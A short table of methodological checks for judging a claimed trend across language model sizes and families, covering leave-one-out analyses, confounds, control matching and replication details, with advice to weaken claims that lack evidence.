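| Do a few models produce the trend? | Leave out the largest models, then each family in turn. |
| What else changes with size? | Compare learning rates, training length, skill at the training task, and the mix of base and instruction-tuned models. |
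| Is the control a fair match? | Compare the prompts and answer lengths in the two training sets. |
| What was new in any replication? | List which seeds, sizes, families, datasets and judges changed and which stayed the same. |

If a check fails, the reader should rewrite the claim so that it no longer depends on the missing evidence.
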